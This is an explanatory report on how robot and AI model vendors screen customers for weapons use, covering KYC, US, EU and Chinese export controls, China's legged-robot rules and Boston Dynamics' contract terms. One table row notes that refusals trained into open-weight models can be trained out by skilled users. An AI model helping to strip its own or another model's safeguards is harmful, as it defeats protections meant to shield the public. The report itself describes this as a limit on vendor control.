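# End-Use Screening of Customers by Robot and AI Model Vendors

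## What end-use screening is and how it can fail

End-use screening is a seller's effort to find out who a buyer is and what the buyer will do with a product that has both peaceful and military uses. It starts before the sale and can continue afterward. Exporters of machine tools, chemicals and electronics have done it for decades because governments require licences for many such sales. Makers of general-purpose robots, companies that rent out computing power and providers of AI models now do versions of it. Their products differ considerably in how much the seller can still see or control after the sale.

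### The basic terms

A dual-use item is a product, program or technology with both civilian and military uses. The European Union's definition includes software, according to EUR-Lex's summary, *Dual-use export controls*. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, uses the term for items with both commercial and "military or proliferation applications". BIS's *Definitions of Terms* adds that US export regulations also cover purely commercial items, so they can apply to a robot that nobody considers military.

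The end user is the person or organisation that finally holds and uses the item, and the end use is what that holder does with it. Project Ploughshares' *The risk of diversion in the arms transfer cycle* criticises the fact that the two are often treated as one. Whether a buyer is well known does not establish whether its purpose is harmless. The end user is also not always the customer on the invoice. The US definition of an end user excludes forwarding agents and intermediaries. The UK government's *End-user undertaking (EUU) form guidance* makes a similar distinction, defining the "consignee" as whoever first receives the goods abroad, who may or may not be the end user.

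Diversion is the transfer of an item to a user or use other than the one declared or authorised. The word has no agreed definition in international law, according to a United Nations report on arms transfers and human rights. *Diversion Analysis Framework* (Malaret Baldo, Martinez Miralles and colleagues, 2023) describes diversion of conventional arms as a rerouting or appropriation that breaks national or international law, at any point in the weapon's life. This description is too narrow for commercial robots and AI services, because the only limit on their use may be the customer's promise to the seller.

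Weaponization means fitting a general-purpose product with a weapon, or using the product to aim, carry or develop one. This definition covers more than attaching weapons to robots, which six manufacturers renounced in a 2022 open letter reproduced in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots*. It also includes using an AI model to help develop a weapon, even if the model is not part of that weapon. Diversion and weaponization can occur separately. A laboratory might quietly resell a robot to a film studio, which is only diversion, or an army might openly buy a robot and mount a gun on it, which is only weaponization.

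### Identity and purpose

Know-your-customer (KYC) procedures are the steps a firm takes to verify who a customer is and assess the risk of serving them. They began in banking. The *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws* by FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that polices financial crime, starts with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks report cash transactions above $10,000 and identify the people conducting them. In December 1998 regulators proposed formal "Know Your Customer" rules for spotting unusual transactions, but they withdrew the proposal the following March. *Banking's Proposed "Know Your Customer" Rules* (Murphy, 2001) reports that one regulator alone had received 254,394 comments, most of them strongly opposed. Small banks objected to the cost, and individuals and businesses objected to the loss of privacy.

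Congress strengthened customer identification requirements in 2001. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) first explicitly required institutions to understand the "nature and purpose" of a customer relationship, a duty it described as implicit until then.

A customer's purpose is harder to check than their identity. At the time of sale, a vendor can use a passport or company register to confirm a name, address or owner. No register records what the customer plans to do with the goods. The customer may be the only person who knows, and the plan can change the day after the goods arrive.

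Banks get around this problem by monitoring how customers use their accounts. Under FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), a bank compares later activity with what it learned at account opening, such as how many deposits to expect in a month. For a low-risk customer, the bank may infer the purpose from the type of account, so someone who rents a safe deposit box need not explain why. The bank also has no blanket duty to collect information on its customers' own customers. Under the international standard, which CFATF's *Recommendation 10* sets out, banks should likewise check that transactions are consistent with what they know of the customer.

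A bank's check on a customer's purpose depends on the customer's money continuing to pass through the bank. A company that has shipped robots has no similar flow of transactions to monitor, so it can adopt KYC's identity checks much more easily than its purpose checks.

### Four points at which a seller can act

A seller can vet the buyer before the sale. Staff compare names with restricted-party lists, which are government lists of people and organisations to whom sales are banned or need a licence. They also ask for an end-user statement, a signed declaration of who will hold the item and why, and look for red flags, which are facts about an order that should prompt more questions. The contract can forbid weapons use or resale and give the seller a right to end the service. The seller can also build technical limits into the product, such as locking software functions or training an AI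 model to refuse certain requests. After the sale, it can monitor use and cut off a customer who breaks the terms.

How many of these exist in practice depends on what the seller hands over.

| Product | Vetting before the sale | Contract terms | Technical limits | Monitoring and cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot shipped in a box | Available, though a distributor may be the only one to meet the buyer | Available, but hard to enforce against later owners | Possible; the owner has the machine and time to defeat them | Only while the robot needs updates, parts or an online account |
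| Rented computing power | Available when the account opens | Available | Caps on quantity; little control over what the customer's code does | Good on the amount and type of work, poor on its content; access can end at once |
| Model reached over the internet | Available, and can be stricter for riskier capabilities | Available | Refusals and filters that run on the provider's own machines | Requests pass through the provider's systems; access can end at once |
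| Open-weight model | Slight; copies circulate beyond the developer's reach | A licence, which binds few people the developer can find | Refusals trained in before release, which a skilled user can train out | None once someone has the file |

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement, so after release the developer can do little about how it is used. At the other extreme, the provider of a hosted model keeps the model itself and can refuse each use.

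Rented computing power falls in between. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies can probably use billing records and basic hardware measurements to distinguish training a large model from running one, and to estimate how much computing each job used, without reading customers' data. But they cannot verify what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. This is a serious gap for end-use screening, because a targeting system and a crop-monitoring system may look alike without that access. The paper's proposals are also aimed at the few customers who build the most advanced models, and someone who trains a small vision model to steer an armed robot would fall well below that level.

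### One order, followed through

Take an invented order. A university laboratory wants ten four-legged robots and buys them through a distributor in its own country.

The purchase order names the distributor, so to vet the end user the manufacturer has to ask who the robots are for. It receives an end-user statement in which a professor declares that the laboratory studies how robots walk on rubble. *The Arms Trade Treaty Preventing Diversion Through End-Use and End-User Controls* (Domit, Stohl and colleagues, 2025), which describes government arms licensing, distinguishes authentication, which is checking that a document is genuine, including its signature and stamp, from verification, which is checking that its contents are true. The manufacturer can authenticate the statement by phoning the university. To verify it, someone has to find out whether the professor publishes on legged robots,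 whether the laboratory has room and money for ten of them, and whether a military institute shares the address.

The manufacturer's contract binds the distributor, but its terms reach the laboratory only if the distributor writes them into its own sale. Domit and colleagues report that arms exporters commonly ask for one of three promises: not to re-export at all, not to re-export without the exporter's prior written consent, or to re-export only where the exporter has expressly permitted it in advance. A robot maker could borrow the second promise and require notice before any resale.

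Technical limits work poorly for this customer. Researchers buy these robots to attach sensors and rewrite the walking software, so they need the same mounting points and low-level access as someone fitting a weapon. The manufacturer can either lock both and lose the sale, or leave them open and rely on the other three points.

After delivery, the manufacturer gets information only when the robots download an update or the laboratory reports a broken leg. If the robots work offline and the laboratory does its own repairs, the manufacturer gets none. It could write a yearly inspection into the contract. Governments have moved in this direction with weapons exports. Domit and colleagues find that more exporting states are adding provisions for cooperation after delivery, which the older guidelines treat as optional.

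### Five ways the order can go wrong

A *lying buyer* has a different purpose from the stated one from the start. A professor may plan to build a gun carrier, or a laboratory may be a front for somebody else. Vetting is the main defence, but good paperwork does not prove that a buyer is honest. Domit and colleagues list failures in the arms trade that include both forged certificates and genuine ones that senior officials supplied to help a diversion.

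In *onward transfer*, the declaration is true when the professor signs it, but the robots end up with someone else. The distributor may keep two and sell them across a border, or the laboratory may sell its old equipment three years later without asking who is buying it. If the laboratory already planned to resell the robots when it ordered them, it belongs with the lying buyers.

A *changed purpose* involves only the original customer. The laboratory studies rubble for two years, then wins a defence grant and mounts a weapon on the robots it already owns. Vetting at the time of the order could not have caught this, because the laboratory had no such plan then. Only the contract, technical limits and later monitoring can help.

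An *ignored warning* is the seller's own failure. Somebody at the manufacturer notices the shared address with the military institute, and the robots ship anyway. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems Inc*, a summary of the criminal case, describes how the chip-design software company Cadence made unlicensed sales between 2015 and 2021 to an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which was under US export restrictions, and to an associated company. Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary made at least 56 exports to the alias, and certain employees of the subsidiary knew who was behind it, according to the court papers cited in Free Malaysia Today's *Cadence to plead guilty and pay US$140mil to US for China sales* (2025). A name search in 2015 would have found no match, because US authorities began adding aliases to the university's listing only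 in 2019. Asking the buyer more questions would have told those employees nothing new. BIS (2025) imposed a $95 million penalty, on top of a settlement with the Justice Department. A seller's knowledge also matters legally, because catch-all controls require a licence for otherwise uncontrolled goods when the seller knows of a forbidden end use or end user.

In *declared military use*, the customer is open about its plans. The laboratory belongs to a defence academy, the professor writes on the form that the robots will carry weapons, and the sale is lawful. Whether screening has failed depends on its purpose. It has succeeded if the seller wanted to obey export law, but if the seller promised the public that its robots would not carry weapons, screening has failed completely and the seller has knowingly broken its promise.

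Real cases can fit more than one description. Cadence's customer lied about its identity by using an alias, but the alias did not deceive the employees who handled the business, so the ignored warning explains more of what happened.

### What would show that screening works

Screening works if it reduces the number of harmful uses. Nobody can directly observe how many there would have been without screening. Sellers tend to have a different figure, the number of customers they turned away.

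Suppose the robot manufacturer refuses forty orders in a year. Some came from honest laboratories with untidy paperwork. Others came from dangerous buyers who then bought a similar robot elsewhere, which is called displacement. Some would-be buyers never applied because they expected questions, so they don't appear in any record. The number of refusals could therefore overstate or understate the benefit of screening. A year with no refusals is equally hard to interpret, since it could mean that all the customers were legitimate or that the staff were careless.

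Domit and colleagues report a 2019 analysis of 75 end-user documents by Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons found in war zones. All 75 were linked to arms that were later diverted. Only 35 clearly named the exporting company, and just 14 gave the exporter's complete address and details. The analysis had no comparison group of documents from transfers that weren't diverted, so the figures cannot show whether gaps in the paperwork predict diversion, or how often sound paperwork prevents it. The diversions are still enough to support a more modest conclusion, which Domit and colleagues also draw, that a stamped form and a signed promise are insufficient by themselves.

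Bank supervisors face a similar problem. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed to separate faults in the design of a bank's anti-money-laundering program from faults in its day-to-day operation. The same distinction applies to robot and AI vendors. A published policy is evidence of how a vendor's screening is designed. If the vendor turns away an investigator who poses as a suspicious buyer, that is evidence of how the screening operates, and it is stronger evidence than the policy alone. Neither measures harm. To measure harm, researchers could compare misuse before and after a vendor began screening, or between similar products with and without screening. They would need to look equally hard for misuse on both sides of the comparison, because a vendor that monitors its customers will find more abuse than one that doesn't.

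## What export-control law asks of a seller

Export-control law requires the seller to work out whether a sale needs a government licence before goods, software or technical know-how leave the country, usually without any official looking at the order. Sales within one country mostly fall outside these rules. A US robot maker selling to a buyer in Texas has no export to license unless it knows the robot will go abroad, so any screening it does of that buyer comes from company policy or other law.

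### From product to licence in four steps

A US exporter first classifies the product. BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, which describes sensitive items by their technical characteristics and gives each entry a code. Items that BIS regulates but has not listed are designated EAR99, according to the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. Sellers do most of this classification themselves. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, gives its staff a model email for asking a vendor for a product's code. If the vendor doesn't know, a scientist or engineer determines the code with the laboratory's export office.

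The seller then looks at the destination. Each entry on the list carries one or more reasons for control, such as national security, and a chart shows which destinations require a licence for each reason. These requirements change over time. In November 2026, for example, BIS added them for advanced computing chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's memo *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

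The seller next searches the restricted-party lists for everyone involved in the deal. The Commerce, State and Treasury departments each keep lists. The most relevant here is BIS's Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutions and people to whom exporters may not send specified items without a licence. A listing can also affect a company's banking. BIS (2024) told banks that its restrictions do not by themselves stop a listed party from receiving financial services, but recommended that banks give a listing heavy weight.

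Finally, the seller considers what it knows about the end use. The last two steps usually matter most for commercial goods, because the majority are classified as EAR99. Berkeley Lab advises that EAR99 goods generally need no licence unless the sale involves an embargoed or sanctioned country, a restricted party or a prohibited end use.

### Companies that listed parties half own

A name search does not find a listed company's subsidiary if the subsidiary trades under another name. BIS tried to close this gap on September 29, 2025 with its Affiliates Rule. According to the law blog International Trade Insights (2025), the rule extended the licence requirements to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed parties. A robot distributor with two listed shareholders, one holding 30 percent and the other 25, would have been subject to the same licence requirements as those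 shareholders.

BIS suspended the rule that November, about six weeks after it took effect, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through January 10, 2027. Until then, a "legally distinct" standard applies. Under this standard, according to the law firm Blank Rome, the restrictions generally apply only to listed parties, although BIS has cautioned exporters to look for red flags when dealing with an unlisted subsidiary.

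China's Ministry of Commerce also wrote a 50 percent ownership test into a notice on rare earths in 2025, then suspended the notice after talks with the United States, according to CTILS's *Chambers Global Practice Guides* (2026). In April 2025 the ministry added 16 US entities to its list of foreign entities to which Chinese firms may not export dual-use items, and it later suspended those measures. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the ministry extended the suspension by two months, citing another round of trade talks. The Chinese and American suspensions end at about the same time, so in January the law may begin requiring exporters in either country to have additional ownership data.

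### Catch-all controls

Catch-all controls are the part of the law closest to end-use screening, because they apply to products that are not on any control list. The US rules cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Chan Robles' *Title 15* reproduces an older version of the nuclear rule. An exporter needs a licence to send any item under US jurisdiction, even a box of bolts, to all but a few countries if it knows at the time of export that the item will be used directly or indirectly in certain nuclear activities.

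The rule on military use, section 744.21 of the US regulations, is narrower and concerns only a handful of named countries. For Russia it has applied to everything under US jurisdiction, but for China only to product types on a supplementary list, which leaves out EAR99 goods. In most of the world, use by an army is not a forbidden end use. If the army of a friendly country buys an EAR99 robot and mounts a machine gun on it, the US seller has normally broken no end-use rule, even if it knew about the gun. Export law therefore does little to enforce a manufacturer's public promise that its robots will stay unarmed.

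The European Union's catch-all is Article 4 of its dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821. It covers unlisted items for three purposes: weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them, military end use in a country under an arms embargo, and parts for military goods exported from the EU without permission. An exporter needs a licence once its national authority tells it that an item may be for one of these purposes. An exporter that becomes aware of such a purpose on its own must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Member states may extend the duty to exporters that only have grounds for suspicion. Like the US rules, the article does not cover an ordinary sale to the army of a country under no embargo.

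China's Export Control Law of 2020 requires a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows, should know or has been notified by the authorities that the goods may endanger national security or be used for terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. "Should know" is a stricter test than actual knowledge, since an exporter can fail it through carelessness alone. *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*, a review by the law firm Zhong Lun, describes a channel the ministry opened in June 2026 for reporting violations involving strategic minerals. Reportable violations include unlicensed exports by firms that should have known of a prohibited use.

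### What counts as knowing

The US rules depend on what the seller knows, and BIS defines knowledge to include awareness of a "high probability" that a fact exists or will come about, as well as certainty. It infers that awareness when someone consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. The high-probability test entered the export rules in 1996, according to the law-school blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement. US anti-bribery law had used it since 1988, applying it to companies whose agents pay bribes on their behalf. A robot maker that sells through a distributor is in a comparable position, because the distributor may know facts that the maker would rather not learn.

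*Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, BIS's official know-your-customer guidance, explains how to act on this definition. The exporter looks for red flags in the information it has. If there are none, it may rely on what the customer has told it and has no general duty to verify it. If there are any, it must inquire about the end use, end user or final destination, and then reassess everything it has learned. It can ship if the red flags have an innocent explanation. If it still has doubts, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a licence application. An exporter that ships despite its doubts risks a finding that it had knowledge.

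In the guidance, BIS also warns against what it calls self-blinding. A firm must not cut off information that would reach it in the normal course of business, for instance by telling sales staff to keep customers from discussing how they will use the product. BIS usually treats such a policy as an aggravating factor when it punishes a violation. It can also attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole firm, so the staff who recognised the alias in the Cadence case could make their employer liable.

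A January 2026 copy of the guidance lists 29 red flags, the last of which belongs to the suspended Affiliates Rule. The first dozen could apply to almost any trade. They include a customer who is reluctant to discuss the end use, has little business background, or offers cash for an expensive item that buyers normally finance. Another is an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business, such as several sophisticated lasers for a small bakery. A buyer may also decline routine installation, training or maintenance, or give a freight forwarder as the final destination. Many of the later flags concern chipmaking and supercomputers, and none mentions robots.

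Some of BIS's red flags apply to robots better than others. Declining training is suspicious in a first-time buyer, but a laboratory that already owns four-legged robots has good reason to decline it. A more useful red flag is a request to service an item that someone has altered for a more advanced use, if that use would normally need a licence for the destination. The seller must resolve the question before going ahead. A repair shop that finds a weapon mount on a robot would have to consider this red flag, although for many countries no licence would be necessary. Another red flag is a new customer that shares managers with a company on the Entity List, especially if the seller used to supply that company. A robot maker can check for this in public company records.

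### China's controls on legged robots

China controls exports of some robots based on their performance, regardless of the buyer's intended use. Its Ministry of Commerce and customs administration set out the criteria in *商务部 海关总署公布对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制的决定* (2026), issued on November 30 as Announcement No. 63. From December 29, 2026, exporters need a licence for any legged robot that meets at least one of seven criteria. The same criteria apply to wheel-legged robots, which have wheels at the ends of their legs, but four of the thresholds are higher. The ministry gave reconnaissance and bomb disposal as examples of military use, according to Stan's *China will require licences to export advanced legged robots from December* (2026). Rui Ma, a China technology analyst interviewed for Associated Press' *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* (2026), thinks the aim is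 to limit the transfer of sensitive technology to foreign militaries. The United States had already banned imports of new foreign-made advanced robots that July, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 30)* (2026).

The table compares the thresholds with two hypothetical four-legged robots without wheels, a large one for inspecting industrial sites and a small one for consumers.

| Criterion | Legged: licence needed at | Wheel-legged: licence needed at | Invented industrial robot | Invented consumer robot |
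|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at rated load | 80 kg or more with battery, or 65 kg or more without | Same | 58 kg with battery, 47 kg without; carries 25 kg | 14 kg with battery, 12 kg without; carries 4 kg |
| Stable operation | 55°C or hotter, or −30°C or colder | Same | −20°C to 50°C | 0°C to 40°C |
| Communications | Radio set or satellite link | Same | Wi-Fi and mobile data | Wi-Fi and Bluetooth |
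| Top speed | 20 km/h | 25 km/h | 16 km/h | 12 km/h |
| Maximum range | 15 km | 25 km | 20 km | 6 km |
| Longest jump | 60 cm | 100 cm | 50 cm | Not published |
| Highest obstacle | 30 cm | 80 cm | 35 cm | 15 cm |

The industrial robot needs a licence because of its 20 km range, though its 35 cm climb alone would have been enough. It may also meet the weight criterion. The notice specifies weight "at rated load" but doesn't make clear whether that includes the load. If it does, the robot weighs 83 kg and meets the criterion. The communications criterion is also unclear, because the notice doesn't define the Chinese word *diantai*, which ordinarily means a radio set and not a Wi-Fi connection. On a broad reading, almost every robot with a wireless link would need a licence.

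The consumer robot is well under the threshold on every figure its maker publishes. Eastmoney's *机器人出口新规发布* (2026), a report in the Chinese financial press, describes light civilian products as unaffected by the controls, which is probably right for this machine. The exporter still has to measure how far the robot jumps, since 60 cm is a modest distance for an agile robot and meeting one criterion is enough for the controls to apply. A software update that lets the robot jump further could also bring later shipments under the controls.

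Exporters cannot avoid the controls by shipping a robot in pieces that join or separate into a controlled machine. One-legged and two-legged robots, including complete humanoids, are exempt regardless of weight or running speed, unless they can join to form a controlled robot. The Associated Press links this exemption to these robots' limited military potential.

The controls also cover integrated joints, meaning drive units that combine parts such as a motor, gearbox, encoder and driver. A joint needs a licence if it was specially designed for a controlled robot and exceeds both 200 newton-metres of torque and 100 newton-metres per kilogram of its own weight. A joint producing 210 newton-metres would therefore need a licence only if it weighed less than 2.1 kg. This entry does not cover a joint designed only for an exempt humanoid, even if the joint is powerful.

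The software controls have no performance threshold and no exemption for humanoids. Exporters need a licence for operating systems, simulation tools, platforms that coordinate robots with cloud and local computers, and systems for collecting data and training models, if these are specially designed for legged robots of any type. The same rule applies to ten kinds of know-how, including dexterous hands, navigation, task decision-making and swarm coordination. Only motion control for basic research is exempt. A humanoid maker can ship the finished machine without a hardware licence but needs a licence to send its training system to a foreign partner. The notice does not explain how to treat an operating system already installed on an exempt robot.

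### End-user statements and later checks in China

Announcement No. 63 has no rules of its own on end-user statements and refers exporters to the general law. Under the Export Control Law, a licence applicant submits documents from the end user, or from the government of the end user's country, that certify the item's end user and end use. The end user must promise not to change the use or pass the item on without the Chinese authorities' permission. An exporter that discovers a possible change must report it immediately. CTILS lists contracts and technical specifications, along with these certificates, among the documents in a rare-earth application. It puts fines under the 2024 dual-use regulations at five to ten times the value of an illegal deal. Those regulations also let the ministry extend its requirements to foreign firms that resell certain Chinese items abroad.

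Checks after delivery depend on whether the ministry can find out what happened to the goods. According to Zhong Lun, the ministry first used its watch list in the first half of 2026, naming Japanese companies whose end users or end uses it could not verify. The list gives foreign buyers a reason to cooperate, because the ministry can add companies that don't answer its questions. How the ministry will handle robots is unknown, since they need no licence until December 29.

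Exporters must also make declarations to customs. For a controlled robot, the exporter must mark the shipment as a dual-use item and give its code. If a robot is close to the thresholds but doesn't meet them, the exporter must declare it uncontrolled and state its specifications, and customs can hold the shipment while it questions those specifications. The notice gives no figure for "close". These declarations cover only the product, so an accurate data sheet for a 14 kg robot satisfies customs even if the buyer plans to attach explosives to it.

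### The same robots from a US seller

Suppose a US company makes the industrial robot and the university laboratory from the invented order is in Brazil. The company first checks the control list. The main US entry for robots covers those specially designed for places with explosive munitions, those that withstand high doses of radiation and those that work above 30,000 metres. Being able to run at 20 km/h or climb a 35 cm step does not bring a robot under this entry. Unless the robot carries something with its own entry, such as certain infrared cameras, it will probably be EAR99 or fall under a light control that requires no licence for Brazil.

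The company then checks the restricted-party lists for the university and the distributor. If neither is listed and nobody has noticed a red flag, it may ship all ten robots. The export rules do not require it to get an end-user statement. A Chinese maker of the same machine would need a licence, a certificate from the end user and a promise against resale.

Suppose the company's staff notice that the laboratory shares an address with a military institute. This is not one of the 29 red flags, but BIS says its examples are only illustrations and tells exporters to consider any abnormal circumstance. The company should ask about it. If the laboratory answers that the institute will put guns on the robots, the company's own policy may forbid that use, but the company still may not need a licence, because Brazil is not one of the countries in the military end-use rule. The result would be different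 if the institute were on the Entity List.

Most small robots are not on control lists because the lists cover capabilities that are rare in civilian products, such as radiation hardening. A small robot is mostly motors, batteries, cameras and processors that ordinary industry uses widely. A threshold low enough to include it would also include harmless machines sold to schools and hobbyists. Even China's list, which regulators wrote specifically for legged robots, excludes consumer models. Control of most small robots therefore depends on the catch-all, which works only if somebody at the seller has reason to suspect a forbidden use.

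In January 2025 BIS created a control-list entry for the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of certain advanced AI models. The January 2026 guidance still included a red flag under which cloud companies should ask some foreign customers whether they intended to export such a model after training it. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed the entry in November 2026. Under the rule that replaced it, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide computing power above a set threshold to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The law covers open-weight models even less, since BIS notes that certain published software is not subject to its regulations, and the catch-alls apply only to items that are.

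### Whether the knowledge standard rewards not asking

A seller who asks what a robot is for may learn something that prevents a sale it could otherwise have made, so critics of the knowledge standard conclude that sellers benefit from staying ignorant.

BIS's language on wilful avoidance and self-blinding works reasonably well against a firm that has to make an effort to remain ignorant. The seller of a large industrial robot usually discusses the customer's site, installs the machine and trains the operators, so it learns about the end use whether it wants to or not. Telling its sales team to avoid discussing the end use would be the conduct that BIS describes.

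A web shop that sells small robots by credit card typically asks for a delivery address but not the purpose of the purchase. It has not blocked any information, because buyers were not offering any, and the guidance allows it to proceed if it sees no red flags. It will also see fewer red flags, because a buyer cannot be reluctant to discuss the end use, evasive about export, or unwilling to accept training if the shop asks about neither subject and offers no training. The critics are largely right about cheap robots sold online, which are the products for which the catch-all matters most.

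In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to its definition of knowledge, which would have made it easier to hold a firm responsible for what it should have realised. The current definition still has the old wording. China's "should know" wording is closer to the proposed standard.

For advanced chips, BIS has rules that don't depend on the seller choosing to ask about end use. One rule, Morrison Foerster explain, requires chip factories to presume that certain advanced designs are controlled unless they can show otherwise, so a factory gains nothing by not asking. Another, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, makes licences for some chip exports to China depend on the recipient using "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. Both methods need a product sensitive enough to justify the burden on honest customers. A regulator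 could hardly presume that every 14 kg robot is a weapon, but it could require sellers to include one question about end use on the order form. US export rules don't require this for EAR99 robots.

The 29th red flag came closest to a duty to investigate. An exporter that knew a foreign company had a listed owner had to determine how much of the company its listed owners held. If the exporter could not, it had to obtain a licence where the owners' restrictions called for one. Because the duty depended on knowing of a listed owner, a firm that never asked about ownership could avoid it. BIS has suspended the red flag along with the rest of the Affiliates Rule.

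## How robot makers vet their buyers

Few small robots are on a control list, so the seller usually decides whether anyone asks the buyer about weapons. Boston Dynamics asks customers how they will use the robot and forbids them to arm it. Ghost Robotics checks which country is buying and lets the customer decide how to use the robot. Unitree, which sells much cheaper machines, asks the buyer for a promise.

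### The 2022 open letter

Six companies signed the open letter of October 2022: Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics. In the text that Axios published, they promise not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and not to support others who do. They also promise to explore technical features that could reduce the risk.

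The companies promise to "carefully review" customers' intended applications "when possible", and each company decides for itself when that is. A maker whose engineers visit the customer's factory can nearly always do a review. A maker that sells through a web shop or a chain of distributors may almost never be able to, so it could review no customers without breaking the promise.

The signatories add that they are "not taking issue with existing technologies" that states use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. They decline to criticise what governments already use, but they still promise not to help others arm the robots they make. On this reading, a signatory that knowingly helps its own country's army mount a rifle on its robot breaks the pledge. A company can adopt a looser reading that exempts military customers, because nobody has the authority to interpret the letter.

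The letter also has no enforcer, provides for no audits, reporting or penalties, and does not define "weapon" or "general purpose". Ghost Robotics, which did not sign, objects in *Robots in the Real World* that "general purpose" is undefined, and argues that elected governments should set the policy instead of companies. Ghost sells to armed forces, so it has a commercial interest in that view, but it is right about the missing definition.

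The signatories concede that their commitment is not enough and ask lawmakers to prohibit misuse. Boston Dynamics has worked on bills in Massachusetts and other states that would ban civilian use of robots with mounted weapons but exempt the military and its contractors, according to *Written Statement of Robert Playter* (2023), which the company's chief executive submitted to a US Senate forum.

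Open Robotics has almost no way to vet the users of ROS, its free set of software tools for building robots, because anyone can download it. Its *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* acknowledges that the software's permissive licences make it "difficult, if not impossible" to limit use in weapons. The organisation can only withhold its staff's help, which it promises to do.

### How Boston Dynamics vets a customer

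Boston Dynamics makes Spot, a four-legged robot used mostly for industrial inspection. According to the company's *FAQ*, it checks every purchase request against the US government's lists of denied persons and entities before authorising a sale. Export law already gives it good reason to run these checks. The company goes beyond the law by refusing to sell to individuals for non-commercial use. This should exclude many of the people who, according to Playter, arm robots to make viral videos.

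Boston Dynamics says in a blog post about the letter that it also talks to prospective customers about their intended uses and stays in contact after the sale. The post does not include the questions staff ask, the answers that would end a sale or the number of buyers refused.

In one of two publicly known abandoned sales, Boston Dynamics refused to sell its Spot robot to a customer who wanted it for a haunted house. Michael Perry, the company's vice president for business development, told the Associated Press in a 2020 interview carried by NDTV that the company refused because "it frames the robot in a negative context". The customer was open about the plan, which was harmless, if unflattering. The refusal is evidence that staff knew the intended use and would give up a sale over it, but not that they could detect a buyer who was lying.

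The other sale was to a firm that supplies police departments, and the plan was to fit Spot with flash-bang grenades, which stun people with light and noise. Semafor's *Worker backlash over flash bang grenades sank Boston Dynamics robot deal*, published in May 2026, reports that the company's ethics committee initially approved the sale after considering how the device could make situations safer for police. When executives announced the deal to staff, employees objected to the committee's reasoning and to the company's inability to control how police would use the robot. The company soon backed out. A spokesperson said the sale risked "undermining our anti-weaponization pledge". She also said that the deal's terms barred use in protest control and that police would have used the robot only against armed or barricaded suspects or in hostage situations.

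Boston Dynamics knew about the grenades, so asking the customer better questions would not have resolved this case. The committee and the employees disagreed about whether the plan was acceptable. A written definition of "weapon" might have settled part of the dispute before the company agreed. The employees also worried about onward supply, since the customer was an equipment firm and the police departments would have been the end users.

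### What the contract lets Boston Dynamics do

Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (version dated December 11, 2025) prohibits intentionally using Spot as a weapon, to "enable any weapon", or to harm or frighten people or animals. "Enable" covers a robot that carries a gun or finds targets for one. The ban also applies to soldiers, and the company sells to armed forces only for unarmed work such as inspecting hazardous places.

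A customer who breaks Boston Dynamics' use rules loses the warranty, and the licence to use the robot's software ends automatically. The company may also disable some or all of the robot's functions. According to its FAQ, it stops updating, servicing, repairing and replacing the robot. The terms normally protect both sides from claims for indirect losses, but the customer loses that protection too.

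These remedies share two weaknesses. First, they depend on use, so a customer who only plans to arm a robot has not triggered them. The company may cancel an order before delivery if the intended use would be illegal, but the cancellation clause does not mention lawful weapons use. Second, the company has to find out about the use. Customers agree that it may use data from their robots to handle support requests and improve its products, but the clause does not mention checking for weapons. Detection is easy when owners publicize their plans, but an owner who wanted a working weapon would have no reason to do so. The art collective MSCHF publicly advertised an event in which strangers on the internet would control a Spot carrying a paintball gun, and Boston Dynamics put out a statement days before it, according to Vice's *Boston Dynamics*.

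The rules on resale are also loose. A university that bought Spot at the academic discount may use it only for academic purposes, but it can resell the robot to a non-academic institution two years after delivery, or sooner if it repays the discount. The clause protects the company's prices and doesn't require the university to ask how the new owner plans to use the robot. The hypothetical laboratory that sells its old robots after three years would comply. The software licence is non-transferable, so the new owner would apparently need permission from Boston Dynamics to run the robot lawfully. The company could vet the new owner at that point, but only if the owner asks for permission.

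Boston Dynamics has much more control over a robot it leases than over one it sells. Its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025) states that the company remains the owner and that the customer may not sublease the robot without its written consent. The company can inspect the robot on ten days' written notice, which gives a customer time to remove a mounted gun but not to recover a robot it has secretly sold. The company can also act before any misuse happens, because credible information that a customer intends to break an important term counts as a default. It may then cancel the lease and repossess the robot wherever it is.

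US police forces that buy or lease Spot must also adopt and publish a policy on their use of it before the first delivery. The policy should address weaponization, privacy, surveillance and civil rights, but the terms do not dictate its content. Residents and reporters can then compare what the police do with what they promised, which adds outside monitoring at no expense to Boston Dynamics.

### Unitree's promise from the buyer

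Unitree, based in China, publishes a disclaimer for its robot dogs in its online shop. In it, buyers promise not to use the product for certain purposes, "including but not limited to" chemical and biological weapons, nuclear facilities, support for terrorism and "any other military purposes that jeopardize national security and interests". They also promise not to use it to develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction.

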